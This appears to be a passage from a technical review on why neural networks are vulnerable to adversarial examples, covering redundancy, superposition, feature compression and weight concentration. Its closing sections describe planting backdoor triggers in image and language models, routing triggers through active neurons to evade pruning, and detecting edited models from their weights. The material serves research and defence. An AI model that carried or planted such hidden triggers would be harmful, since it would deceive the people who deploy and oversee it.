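The redundancy claim attributes adversarial examples to decision logic left over from training. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) proved in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* that adversarial examples also arise in untrained networks. These networks have random weights, and the sign of their single output serves as the label.

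The simplest case is one weighted sum of d inputs with random weights. Scale the input to a length of √d and the weights so that the slope is about 1. Positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, so the score is typically only about 1 or −1. Moving the input a distance of slightly more than 1 in the right direction then flips the sign. As a share of the input's length, that is about

1 / √d,

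or 1.8% for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

Bartlett and colleagues extended this to ReLU networks with several layers. They showed that the slope of a random network hardly changes within a fairly large distance of any given input, so the network behaves almost like a single weighted sum there. One step along the slope, again of size proportional to 1/√d, then flips the sign of the output with high probability. The proof needs a fixed number of layers, none of them too narrow compared with the widest. If the number of layers instead grows fast enough with d, a random network gives almost the same output for every input, so an attacker cannot flip the sign by changing the input.

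The output's sign flips because the network stays nearly linear, so the proof establishes the linearity hypothesis for random networks. The proof doesn't depend on an attacker driving idle neurons to unusual values, even if every neuron in a random network counts as unneeded because the network has no task.

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay close enough to linear for their argument to apply. They also point out that the law of robustness doesn't explain how common adversarial examples are, because a function can be steep in one place and flat around most images.

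### More redundancy in robust networks

If redundancy made networks fragile, adversarial training should reduce it. Two studies of trained image classifiers found that it does the opposite.

Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, compared the feature maps within each part of a network. They grouped maps with a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means that one map is a positive multiple of the other, and counted a map as redundant if its group contained at least one other map. Adversarially trained networks had more redundant maps than ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The number rose with the strength of the attacks used in training, and the effect was largest in networks with the most capacity.

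Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, picked neurons at random from the last hidden layer of a network trained on ImageNet. They then trained a new output layer on those neurons alone to classify a different set of images. Using 20% of the 2,048 neurons in a ResNet50's last hidden layer gave an accuracy on CIFAR-10 within 5% of the whole layer's. Almost any random choice of the same size did equally well, so they call the redundancy "diffused" through the layer.

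The table gives the share of a layer's neurons that could be discarded at random while still keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy. All three networks had ordinary training.

| Network | Neurons in layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

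How much of a layer is redundant depends on the task and on the layer's width. The ResNet50 could lose 90% of the layer's neurons when classifying the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but only 20% when classifying 102 kinds of flower. When Nanda and colleagues retrained the ResNet50 with only eight neurons in that layer, it needed more than 90% of them.

An adversarially trained ResNet50 was even more redundant than the ordinary one. A random tenth of the layer's neurons, about 205, were over 90% similar to the whole layer, on a measure that compares how each set of neurons arranges the same images relative to one another. The ordinary ResNet50 needed a larger share of its neurons to reach the same similarity.

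These findings may differ from the pruning results, in which robust networks tolerated the loss of weights less well than ordinary ones, because the networks were tested on different images. The pruning studies measured accuracy under attack, while Nanda and colleagues used clean images. A robust network may have many neurons that it can do without on clean images but needs under attack. These neurons could protect it as Suri and Evans suggested, if an attacker can't mislead all of them at once.

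The extra redundancy could also be a side effect of adversarial training. If the training removes fragile features from a network, the same number of neurons has fewer distinct features to represent, so more neurons will end up alike. Neither study tested whether the similar neurons contribute to robustness.

Carletti and colleagues found that robust networks still compute some fragile features. They took an adversarially trained ResNet18 for CIFAR-10, froze everything except the output layer, and retrained that layer on clean images. With perturbations limited to a Euclidean norm of 3 in both adversarial training and testing, clean accuracy rose from 59.3% to 67.7%, while accuracy under attack fell from 22.9% to 8.7%. The hidden neurons had not changed, so the drop in robustness came from the new output weights, which gave more influence to features that an attacker could manipulate.

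### Separating harmless copies from dangerous neurons

A defender of the redundancy claim can answer much of this evidence by limiting the claim to neurons that are idle or balanced on ordinary data but cause errors on other inputs. A network's width and its number of similar feature maps don't show how many of its neurons are harmful in this way and how many are harmless copies. A wide network could therefore have thousands of harmless copies and very few harmful neurons, and adversarial training could add copies while removing harmful neurons.

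The distinction is real, and some of the evidence is consistent with it. Carletti and colleagues found that robust networks have more feature maps that are active almost everywhere on every image, so these maps aren't idle on ordinary data. But the researchers didn't count the remaining idle maps or check whether small changes could activate them.

The narrower claim still doesn't explain the results on width. Suppose that each idle neuron has a one in a thousand chance of letting an attacker change the answer for a given image, independently of the others. With 100 idle neurons, about 10% of images would be vulnerable. With 1,000, about 63% would be. Since wider networks have more prunable neurons, they should be more fragile unless the chance per neuron falls at least as fast as the number of these neurons grows. It could fall that fast, for example because individual outgoing weights tend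 to be smaller in wider layers, but this is an additional assumption that would need to be tested by measurement.

Testing the narrower claim, as with pruning, would require identifying the dangerous neurons before running any attack. One way is to take networks of different widths and list the neurons in each that stay inactive on the training images. Researchers could then use a verifier to determine which of these neurons an allowed change to an image can activate, and how far that could move the scores. If the narrower claim is right, the total possible change in the scores should predict a network's adversarial accuracy better than its width does. The networks that Corsi and colleagues trained are small enough for a first attempt.

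## The opposite explanation: too few neurons

Gorton and Lewis attribute adversarial examples to a shortage of neurons rather than a surplus. A layer with n neurons outputs n numbers, so it has n dimensions. If a network has to represent more than n features in that layer, some of them must share dimensions, and changing one feature then disturbs others. Researchers call this superposition. Elhage and colleagues, who studied it in small artificial networks in 2022, suggested that it might make networks easier to attack.

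### How an attacker can use overlapping features

Suppose that a layer represents feature i by a direction vᵢ, an arrow of length 1. If the features are present with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, the layer's output is

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

Later layers can estimate the strength of feature j from the dot product of vⱼ and h, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the products. As Stevinson and colleagues set out, this reading equals

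reading of j = aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ · (vⱼ · vᵢ) over all the other features i.

The sum is the interference. It is zero if the arrows are all at right angles to each other, because their dot products are then zero, but only n such arrows fit in n dimensions.

For example, two neurons (without a ReLU) could hold three features as arrows 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each pair has a dot product of −0.5. If only the first feature is present, with a strength of 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU in the next layer turns the negative readings into zero, so the network recovers all three strengths exactly. The trouble starts when several features are present at once. With the first feature at 1, raising the other two by 0.4 each lowers its reading to

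1 − 0.5 · 0.4 − 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.6.

The attacker hasn't changed the first feature, but a later neuron that fires only when this reading is above 0.7 is now inactive. Neither of the two neurons is redundant. Without the second one, the network could no longer tell the second feature from the third, so pruning would make the crowding worse.

In a large layer, the overlaps can be much smaller. If 1,000 features each have a dot product of 0.02 with a target feature, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.02, the target's reading rises by 1,000 · 0.02 · 0.02 = 0.4. This is the same arithmetic as in the linearity hypothesis, with features in place of pixels. Ordinary inputs rarely cause such a shift because most features are absent from any one input, and a negative constant in the next neuron can cancel the small interference that remains. Gorton and Lewis point out that this works only while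 the total interference stays small, and an attacker can choose a combination of features that makes it large.

Overlap doesn't always change the answer, though. Suppose the network in the three-feature example picks the feature with the highest reading. The difference between the first two readings is 1.5 · (a₁ − a₂), so the strongest feature always has the highest reading, and the attack fails.

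With four features pointing right, up, left and down, the same kind of network can give the wrong answer. The reading for "right" is now its own strength minus the strength of "left". Suppose "right" starts at 1, "up" at 0.8 and the others at 0. If "right" falls by 0.07 while "up" and "left" each rise by 0.07, the readings become 0.86 for "right" and 0.87 for "up". The answer flips to "up", even though "right" is still the stronger feature, at 0.93 against 0.87. Without overlap, the answer could flip only when the true ranking did, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

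### Evidence from toy networks and a real one

Gorton and Lewis offer four lines of evidence. In the first, which is theoretical, they argue that superposition could account for six known facts about adversarial examples. For instance, the changes to the input look like noise because an attack pushes many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. Adversarial training lowers accuracy because a network that reduces overlap has room for fewer features. These explanations are plausible, but people already knew the facts, so explaining them doesn't test the hypothesis very hard.

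The toy experiments test it better. Each toy network takes in 100 features, squeezes them through 20 hidden neurons and tries to rebuild all 100. If features are usually absent, the network can afford to let them overlap, so Gorton and Lewis could control superposition through the data. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. They measured superposition as

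features per dimension = (sum of the squared weights) / (number of hidden neurons),

since a feature that the network represents has an arrow of length about 1. (The paper prints the number of features as the divisor, but then the ratio couldn't rise much above 1.)

The attack changed each input by 10% of the average input length, in the direction that most increased the error. Networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable. For another attack, which targets each output feature separately, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99. Vulnerability dipped once, where features formed opposite pairs. Each feature in a pair overlaps with only one other, so an attacker may have few overlaps to combine.

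This experiment is causal, since the researchers set the sparsity and superposition changed as a result. But changing the sparsity also changed the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the sparse networks look more robust, because fewer of their output neurons are active and can transmit a change in the input.

They then reversed the experiment and trained toy networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These networks had fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones trained on equally sparse data, and in the two networks they compared in detail, the average interference was about half as large. So adversarial training reduces superposition, at least in toy networks. This doesn't show that the reduction made the networks robust. Adversarial training may instead discard fragile features, as in the toy models of *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*,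 which leaves fewer features to represent.

For ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could not set the amount of superposition and did not know the true features, so they used sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's output from a few active features out of a long list, which should be harder when there is more superposition. Gorton and Lewis compared an ordinary ImageNet network with three that others had adversarially trained at increasing strengths. The autoencoders rebuilt the layer outputs of the adversarially trained networks more accurately.

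The adversarial training was a real intervention, but the autoencoder's error is only an indirect measure of superposition. Gorton and Lewis could think of nothing other than reduced superposition that would lower it. Carletti, Nanda and their colleagues found more near-duplicate neurons in robust networks, which suggests another possible cause. A layer full of near-duplicates varies in fewer ways, so it should be easier to reconstruct from a few features whether or not the features overlap.

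Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features were active on 100,000 images, before and after two attacks.

| Part of ResNet18 | Clean | One-step attack | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Block 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Block 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Block 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Block 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

The jump to 351 would be expected if attacks worked by activating many overlapping features. But it is a correlation, and any unfamiliar input might need more features to describe it. The one-step attack can also fool ordinary networks, yet it barely raised the count in the last block.

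### Interference patterns and transfer

Stevinson and colleagues built a task in which they could remove superposition altogether. The input contains several numbers for each of k classes, and the correct label is the class whose numbers have the largest sum. The network must pass this information through m hidden neurons. Because the input determines the correct label, the researchers could recompute the label after every attack. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct label.

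When the network had as many hidden neurons as classes, it represented the classes at right angles to each other. The researchers made 1,000 attempts to attack this network and found no adversarial examples at any size of change they tried. Attacks succeeded when there were fewer neurons than classes, and adversarial accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added classes while keeping the number of neurons fixed. Adding classes also gives attacks more wrong classes to target, so the complete failure of attacks with equal numbers of neurons and classes is the stronger result. It is causal evidence that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples, in a network with few other possible weaknesses.

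They also derived the most efficient attack on this network. Let w_s and w_t be the arrows for the correct class and the attacker's target, and let v be the arrow along which one input number moves the hidden layer. The best change to that number is proportional to

v · (w_t − w_s).

An attacker therefore changes even the evidence for unrelated classes if their arrows point partly from w_s towards w_t. Changes found by projected gradient descent matched this formula closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. But the network is linear, so the formula is just the gradient of the difference between two scores, and a gradient attack would match it with or without superposition.

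The formula is more useful for explaining transfer. It contains only dot products, so rotating the whole arrangement of arrows leaves the best attack unchanged. Two networks with the same arrangement, up to a rotation, have the same weaknesses. To test this, Stevinson and colleagues varied how the features occur together in the training data:

- With independent features, different training runs produced different arrangements, and 5% of attacks transferred.
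- With features that occur in pairs, the arrangements were partly alike, and 33% transferred.
- With features linked in a ring, so that neighbours often occur together, the arrangements were nearly identical, and 98% transferred.

The researchers controlled the data, so the data caused the difference in transfer. The claim that the arrangement of features plays a role is based on the theory and on the arrangement's correlation with transfer. If real images behave the same way, this result would help explain why separately trained networks make the same mistakes. It is also compatible with attacks like Nakkiran's, which fool only one network, because features that rarely occur together could be arranged differently each time a network is trained.

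Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on real images. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they compared how much the altered pixels changed each class's score with the change predicted from the overlap between class arrows. The table shows the correlation between the two, excluding the original and target classes, for each width of the narrow layer as a share of the number of classes.

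| Dataset | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Part of this trend follows from the arithmetic of the scores, each of which is a dot product between a class arrow and the narrow layer's output. When that layer has only two dimensions, as it does for CIFAR-10 in the first column, any push that favours the target over the original class must point within 90 degrees of w_t − w_s. This leaves little freedom in how the other eight classes' scores change. With ten dimensions there are many more ways to push. The correlation also describes only the shape of an attack, not how easily attacks succeed.

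Superposition can't be necessary for adversarial examples, because logistic regression has them too, and it has no hidden layer where features could share neurons. Stevinson and colleagues don't claim that superposition is necessary.

### Classifiers that use too few features

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue instead, in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, that networks are vulnerable because they use too little of the information that separates the classes. An attacker only has to change the small part that the network uses.

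The paper's simplest example has d random points in d dimensions, each with its own label. Every coordinate has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so a point typically lies about √d from the centre and about √(2d) from any other point. A classifier that picks the label of the nearest known point therefore withstands any change smaller than about half the distance between points, or √(2d)/2. The network in the example gives each point a score of 1 for its own label and 0 for every other label. The proof treats the network as linear, so each label's score is a single weighted sum of the inputs. The weights for the last label must be at right angles to the other d − 1 points for those points to score 0, which leaves only one possible direction in d dimensions.

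The last point extends only about 1 unit in that direction. An attacker can remove this part to lower the correct label's score to 0, then make a second small change to raise another label's score to 1. The total change is typically about 2, however large d is. With 3,072 inputs, as in a CIFAR-10 image, the nearest-point classifier would withstand changes of up to about 39. The gap between these two distances grows in proportion to √d.

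Gao and colleagues use this comparison to argue against the linearity hypothesis. Both the network and the nearest-point classifier are more sensitive to deliberate changes than to random ones, by a factor of about √d, so this difference can't explain why the network is so much worse than the best possible classifier.

Wang, Gao and Qi concluded nearly the opposite, that a single extra feature ruins robustness and that a classifier using only some of the judge's features is safe. The disagreement is largely about scale. A classifier can safely ignore features if the ones it keeps separate the classes widely. In the example by Gao and colleagues, the points lie about 78 apart, but the one direction the network keeps separates the last point from the others by only about 1.

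This fragility isn't really due to a shortage of neurons, because the size of the successful change doesn't depend on how many hidden neurons the network has. A very wide network could be just as fragile. The example is also extreme. Random points have no common structure to learn, so the network can only memorise them, and requiring scores of exactly zero forces it into a single direction. Gao and colleagues extend the theory to networks with nonlinear neurons and to far more data points. In photographs, however, many images share each label, and a network could use what they have in common.

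### A few very sensitive directions

Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied what happens when a few neurons or directions dominate a layer. Such a layer is compressible, because removing the rest of it barely changes its output. They hypothesize that if the overall size of the weights stays the same, concentrating it in fewer neurons or directions makes the layer more sensitive along them.

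A layer's weights form a matrix W, which stretches a change to the layer's input by different amounts in different directions. In spectral compressibility, a few of these directions dominate. Barsbey and colleagues prove that

largest stretch ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) · (√h / k) · ‖W‖.

Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, h is the number of neurons in the layer, and k is the number of dominant directions. The remaining directions account for a share ε of the total stretch. β measures how uneven the dominant directions are, with the weakest stretching 1 − β times as much as the strongest. The limit on how much a layer can magnify a small change is higher when fewer directions dominate and when those directions are more uneven.

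If h = 100 and ‖W‖ = 10, weights that stretch all 100 directions equally stretch each by a factor of 1, and the formula also gives 1. If the weights stretch only four directions equally, each stretch is 5, but the formula gives 25. So the limit rises with the stretch but can be far too high.

The version for neurons concerns the maximum norm. It limits the largest total of absolute weights feeding any one neuron, which is also the most that neuron's total can move when every input moves by up to 1:

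largest total ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) · ((√(hr) + hε′) / k) · ‖W‖.

In this case k counts dominant neurons, and r and ε′ describe in the same way how concentrated each neuron's own incoming weights are. To cover a whole network, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the layers' limits together and correct for how well the dominant parts of one layer line up with those of the next. If L is the result, δ is the size limit on the attack and there are two classes, then

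average loss under attack ≤ average ordinary loss + δ · L · (size of the output weights).

An upper limit on the damage can't show that the damage occurs, so the argument depends largely on experiments. On MNIST, the researchers trained a network of 400 hidden neurons with a penalty that concentrates the weights in a few directions, and rescaled the weights after every step to keep ‖W‖ constant. As the penalty grew, adversarial accuracy fell sharply. The attacks lined up more closely with the dominant directions and moved the hidden layer's output further. Across a set of networks with two hidden layers, the limit correlated at 0.947 with the measured rise in loss under attack.

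They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 and a vision transformer. Adversarial training raised robustness overall, but the more compressible networks were still more fragile. The weakness also persisted when the researchers trained a compressible network on CIFAR-100, froze it and trained a new output layer on CIFAR-10.

In another comparison, increasing the overall size of the weights without concentrating them made the network more vulnerable to attacks tailored to each image. Concentrating the weights also made it vulnerable to universal attacks, in which a single alteration works on many different images. This would happen if the network were sensitive to changes in the same few directions for every input.

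These experiments are causal, because the researchers set the amount of concentration themselves. Keeping ‖W‖ constant does bias the experiments somewhat toward finding that concentration hurts robustness, since the dominant parts have to grow as the others shrink. Without the rescaling, an ordinary penalty on whole neurons both concentrates the weights and makes them smaller, which have opposite effects on robustness. Barsbey and colleagues report that the effect of concentration eventually outweighs that of smaller weights. This might be why robustness first rose and then fell as Guo and colleagues pruned more weights, although they removed single weights rather than whole neurons.

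A compressible layer has many redundant neurons, so networks with many of them may well be fragile. But the weakness lies in the few dominant neurons that the network needs. The attack works through these, and deleting the redundant neurons leaves them in place. In the experiments, removing filters from a compressible network never made it more robust than the uncompressed ordinary network.

### The 2026 dispute over superposition

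The superposition account assumes that real networks pack unrelated features together. Much of the evidence came from polysemantic neurons, which fire for several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field, himself included, had misread this evidence.

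Cammarata works at Goodfire, the company where Gorton and Lewis did their study. In 2019 he and Chris Olah had found a group of neurons in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of neurons that later neurons would use to recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published example. He also trained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the last layer's neurons in the original, but 99% to 100% of them are easy to interpret in the new version. He repeated this over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that small networks use broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of combining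 unrelated ones.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, but other studies of language models suggest the same thing. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output, and found that it added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated kinds of question, about the password cracker John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

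In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, again including Lewis, zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in a Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. The study still found some neurons that are "genuinely polysemantic". In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss for 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

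If the critics are right, the superposition account loses much of its support in the middle layers of real networks. The lower autoencoder error in robust ResNet18s would then need another explanation, such as duplicate neurons. The toy results would still be correct, but the toy networks would differ from real ones in a way that matters for explaining adversarial examples.

The explanation would still apply where a network has to distinguish more things than it has dimensions. As Stevinson and colleagues point out, ResNet18 computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers, and Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096. The directions for those classes or tokens can't all be at right angles, even if each neuron responds to only one feature. Chan (2024), in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, in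 which a neuron responds to several features. For example, if two features lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, but the features are at right angles and don't interfere. So neither finding polysemantic neurons nor finding fewer of them settles whether a network uses superposition.

The studies of language models also describe what neurons do on ordinary text, but an attacker chooses other inputs. Weak activations that hardly matter on average might matter a great deal if someone made them all push the output the same way. An attacker also needs to know what activates a neuron, as well as what it adds to the output. The "John" neuron has one effect but two unrelated triggers, so text about one subject might influence an answer about the other. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one reason for studying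 the insides of models was to anticipate their behaviour in unexpected situations.

Cammarata's networks allow a direct test. The original InceptionV1 and the improved one have the same size and training data but differ greatly in how mixed their neurons look. If superposition in the original's late layers made it fragile, the improved network should resist strong attacks noticeably better. Equal fragility would mean that mixed neurons, whatever their cause, contributed little to the original's fragility.

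### Spare neurons in a crowded layer

A network can have both surplus neurons and crowded features, because a layer may vary in far fewer dimensions than it has neurons. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers for CIFAR-10 without a narrow layer and increased the weight decay. The last layer before the class scores always had 384 neurons, but the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of its variation fell from 29 to 6. By Casper and colleagues' measure, 378 of the 384 neurons would then be redundant. Yet the network had to fit ten classes into six dimensions, so the directions representing them had to overlap. As the number of dimensions fell, the correlation between attacks and overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

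In such a layer, neither deleting near-copies nor adding more would relieve the crowding. The network would have to use its spare neurons for new dimensions, which requires different training. We therefore can't decide between the two explanations by counting neurons alone. We also need to count the dimensions and measure the overlaps between features.

To separate the causes, one could train two networks of the same width on the same data, adding to one a penalty that pushes the class arrows towards right angles without changing the overall size of the weights. The arrows can all be at right angles only if there are at least as many dimensions as classes. If crowding causes the fragility, the penalty should raise adversarial accuracy under an adaptive attack, with the largest rise between classes whose arrows overlap most in the network without the penalty. If idle neurons cause the fragility,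 the penalty should make little difference, because those neurons and their outgoing weights would remain.

Another helpful experiment, which has not been run, would reset idle neurons to their clean values during an attack. In a crowded layer, the network should still give the wrong answer, because the neurons that carry the interference are also active on ordinary images. A third experiment could shrink only the layer's most sensitive directions to test whether a few dominant neurons are responsible instead.

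## Unused neurons and planted behaviour

The evidence so far doesn't show that ordinary training leaves dangerous idle neurons in a network, but an attacker who can change the network could put them there. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reproduced a backdoor in a face recognition network. The network identified 97.8% of ordinary photographs correctly but identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as the same person.

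An attacker plants a backdoor by changing the training data or the weights before anyone uses the network, but makes an adversarial example by leaving the network as it is and searching for a change to one input. A backdoor's trigger can therefore be as large and visible as a pair of sunglasses, and the same trigger works on almost any input. Liu and colleagues don't expect defences against adversarial examples to stop backdoors, because a network with a backdoor has in a sense learned correctly from bad data.

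### Pruning dormant neurons

Liu and colleagues studied backdoors in networks that recognise faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. Some neurons were dormant on ordinary inputs but fired when the trigger was present, which suggested that pruning might remove the backdoor. They measured the average activity of each feature map in the last convolutional layer on clean inputs, then removed maps, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs had fallen by more than 4%. The backdoor's success rate fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Pruning has never worked nearly as well against adversarial examples in ordinary networks.

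Most of the dormant neurons apparently had nothing to do with the backdoor, though. The first neurons pruned responded neither to clean inputs nor to the trigger, and the attack's success rate dropped only after 68% to 82% of the feature maps had been removed.

Retraining the network on clean data is a less reliable defence, because it barely changes neurons that stay dormant on that data. Retraining alone removed the face backdoor completely, but it reduced the attack's success rate only from 77% to 43.5% for speech and from 99.1% to 92.1% for traffic signs.

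### Backdoors in active neurons

Liu and colleagues then showed how an attacker could get around pruning by making the trigger work through neurons that ordinary inputs also activate. In the face network, pruning did not stop this backdoor until accuracy on clean inputs had fallen below 23%. A backdoor doesn't need neurons of its own, because a trigger can change how strongly a neuron fires or suppress a normally active one.

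Their answer was fine-pruning, which prunes the dormant neurons and then briefly retrains the network on clean data. Pruning removes a backdoor in dormant neurons, and retraining can change the active neurons that carry the other kind of backdoor. The table gives the backdoor's success rate. For traffic signs, where the attacker wants any wrong answer, this is the share of normally correct answers that the trigger makes wrong.

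| Network | Backdoor mainly in | No defence | Retraining only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Dormant neurons | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Active neurons | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Dormant neurons | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Active neurons | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Dormant neurons | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Active neurons | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

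Fine-pruning never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points. But *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022) reports that newer attacks could evade most of the leading defences, and it counts fine-pruning as a leading defence. Some of these attacks use subtler triggers, such as a slight warping of the whole image.

Later defences stopped relying on dormancy. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) introduces a method that perturbs the neurons' weights to cause as many errors as possible on clean data, then prunes the neurons most sensitive to the perturbation. In a backdoored network, most of the inputs misclassified this way are assigned the planted label. For language models, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that researchers still haven't agreed on a practical defence, and that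 backdoors have survived standard safety training.

### What planted triggers imply for the redundancy claim

In *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024) attribute backdoors to "numerous redundant neurons" in which attackers can hide them. Attackers can repurpose little-used neurons to carry a trigger while leaving the model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021) show this theoretically in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, and a Microsoft study by Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), *Lazare, veni foras*, also shows it.

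This supports the surplus, influence and reach steps of the redundancy claim, but the attacker creates the influence and the reach by changing the weights. The silent neuron in the two-input classifier was dangerous because we gave it an invented outgoing weight of 50. Planting a backdoor likewise gives a neuron weights that training may never have produced. A trigger can also be a word or a visible object, which can activate a neuron more easily than a change of a few brightness steps per pixel.

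Some evidence for the use step comes from networks that already have a backdoor. Mu and colleagues ran ordinary untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 networks. In a clean network, the adversarial examples were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, with about 11% in each. In networks with a backdoor, more than 40% landed in the backdoor's target class, and they produced features similar to those of images with the trigger. Mu and colleagues suspect that the attack finds and activates the neurons that carry the backdoor. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) suggests the same explanation.

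Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, used this effect as a defence. They planted "trapdoors" in networks so that attacks would follow them and produce a pattern of neuron activity that a detector could recognise. Six standard attacks produced this pattern at least 94% of the time, although attacks tailored to the trapdoors weakened the defence. The trapdoors changed the route that attacks took, but the networks were already easy to fool. Without the detector, nearly all the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, and they succeeded about as often on networks with no trapdoors.

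### Triggers that nobody planted

Ordinary networks have triggers of a sort. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports finding 315 "natural backdoors" in 56 normally trained models, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture changed the answer to a chosen label for 93.8% of the ImageNet validation images. In a model that judges whether film reviews are positive, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the classification of 90% of the reviews tested.

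Fine-pruning should have removed many of these triggers if they worked through dormant neurons, but Tao and colleagues found that it removed hardly any. They also constructed triggers using three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on networks with other designs, where most still worked more than 70% of the time. They conclude that natural triggers come mainly from the training data and exploit features that networks normally learn. This agrees with the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues.

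The count of 315 depends on what one accepts as a trigger. Some of the triggers mix in half of an image from another class, which unsurprisingly changes the answer. The search found no sign that dormant neurons with accidental triggers are common, but it doesn't rule them out, since fine-pruning could miss a few. The planted examples can't be used to estimate how often such neurons arise by chance.

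### Detecting edited neurons

A backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out, so testing its answers is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues therefore inspect the weights. Their detector uses five measures of how unusual the neurons' weights are in size or direction, and combines them into a probability that someone has edited the model. It doesn't need the original model for comparison.

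The researchers had 114 edited and 103 unedited models, and held back 66 of these to test the detector. They also asked two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to inspect all 217 models without telling them anything about the trigger or where to look.

| Method | Edited models flagged | Unedited models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% |
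| Detector with five measures | 91.4% | 9.7% |

GPT-6 Astra never declared a model clean and gave no verdict on 99% of the unedited ones. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly cleared 93.2% of the unedited models but also cleared 41.2% of the edited ones.

The detector flagged 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 unedited ones. These samples are small, so the true rate of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. Even at the observed 9.7%, false alarms would be a problem for a website that hosts many models. If 100 out of 100,000 models had a backdoor, the detector would flag about 91 of them along with nearly 9,700 harmless ones. It would be useful for choosing which models to inspect more closely, but a flag alone would be weak evidence of tampering.

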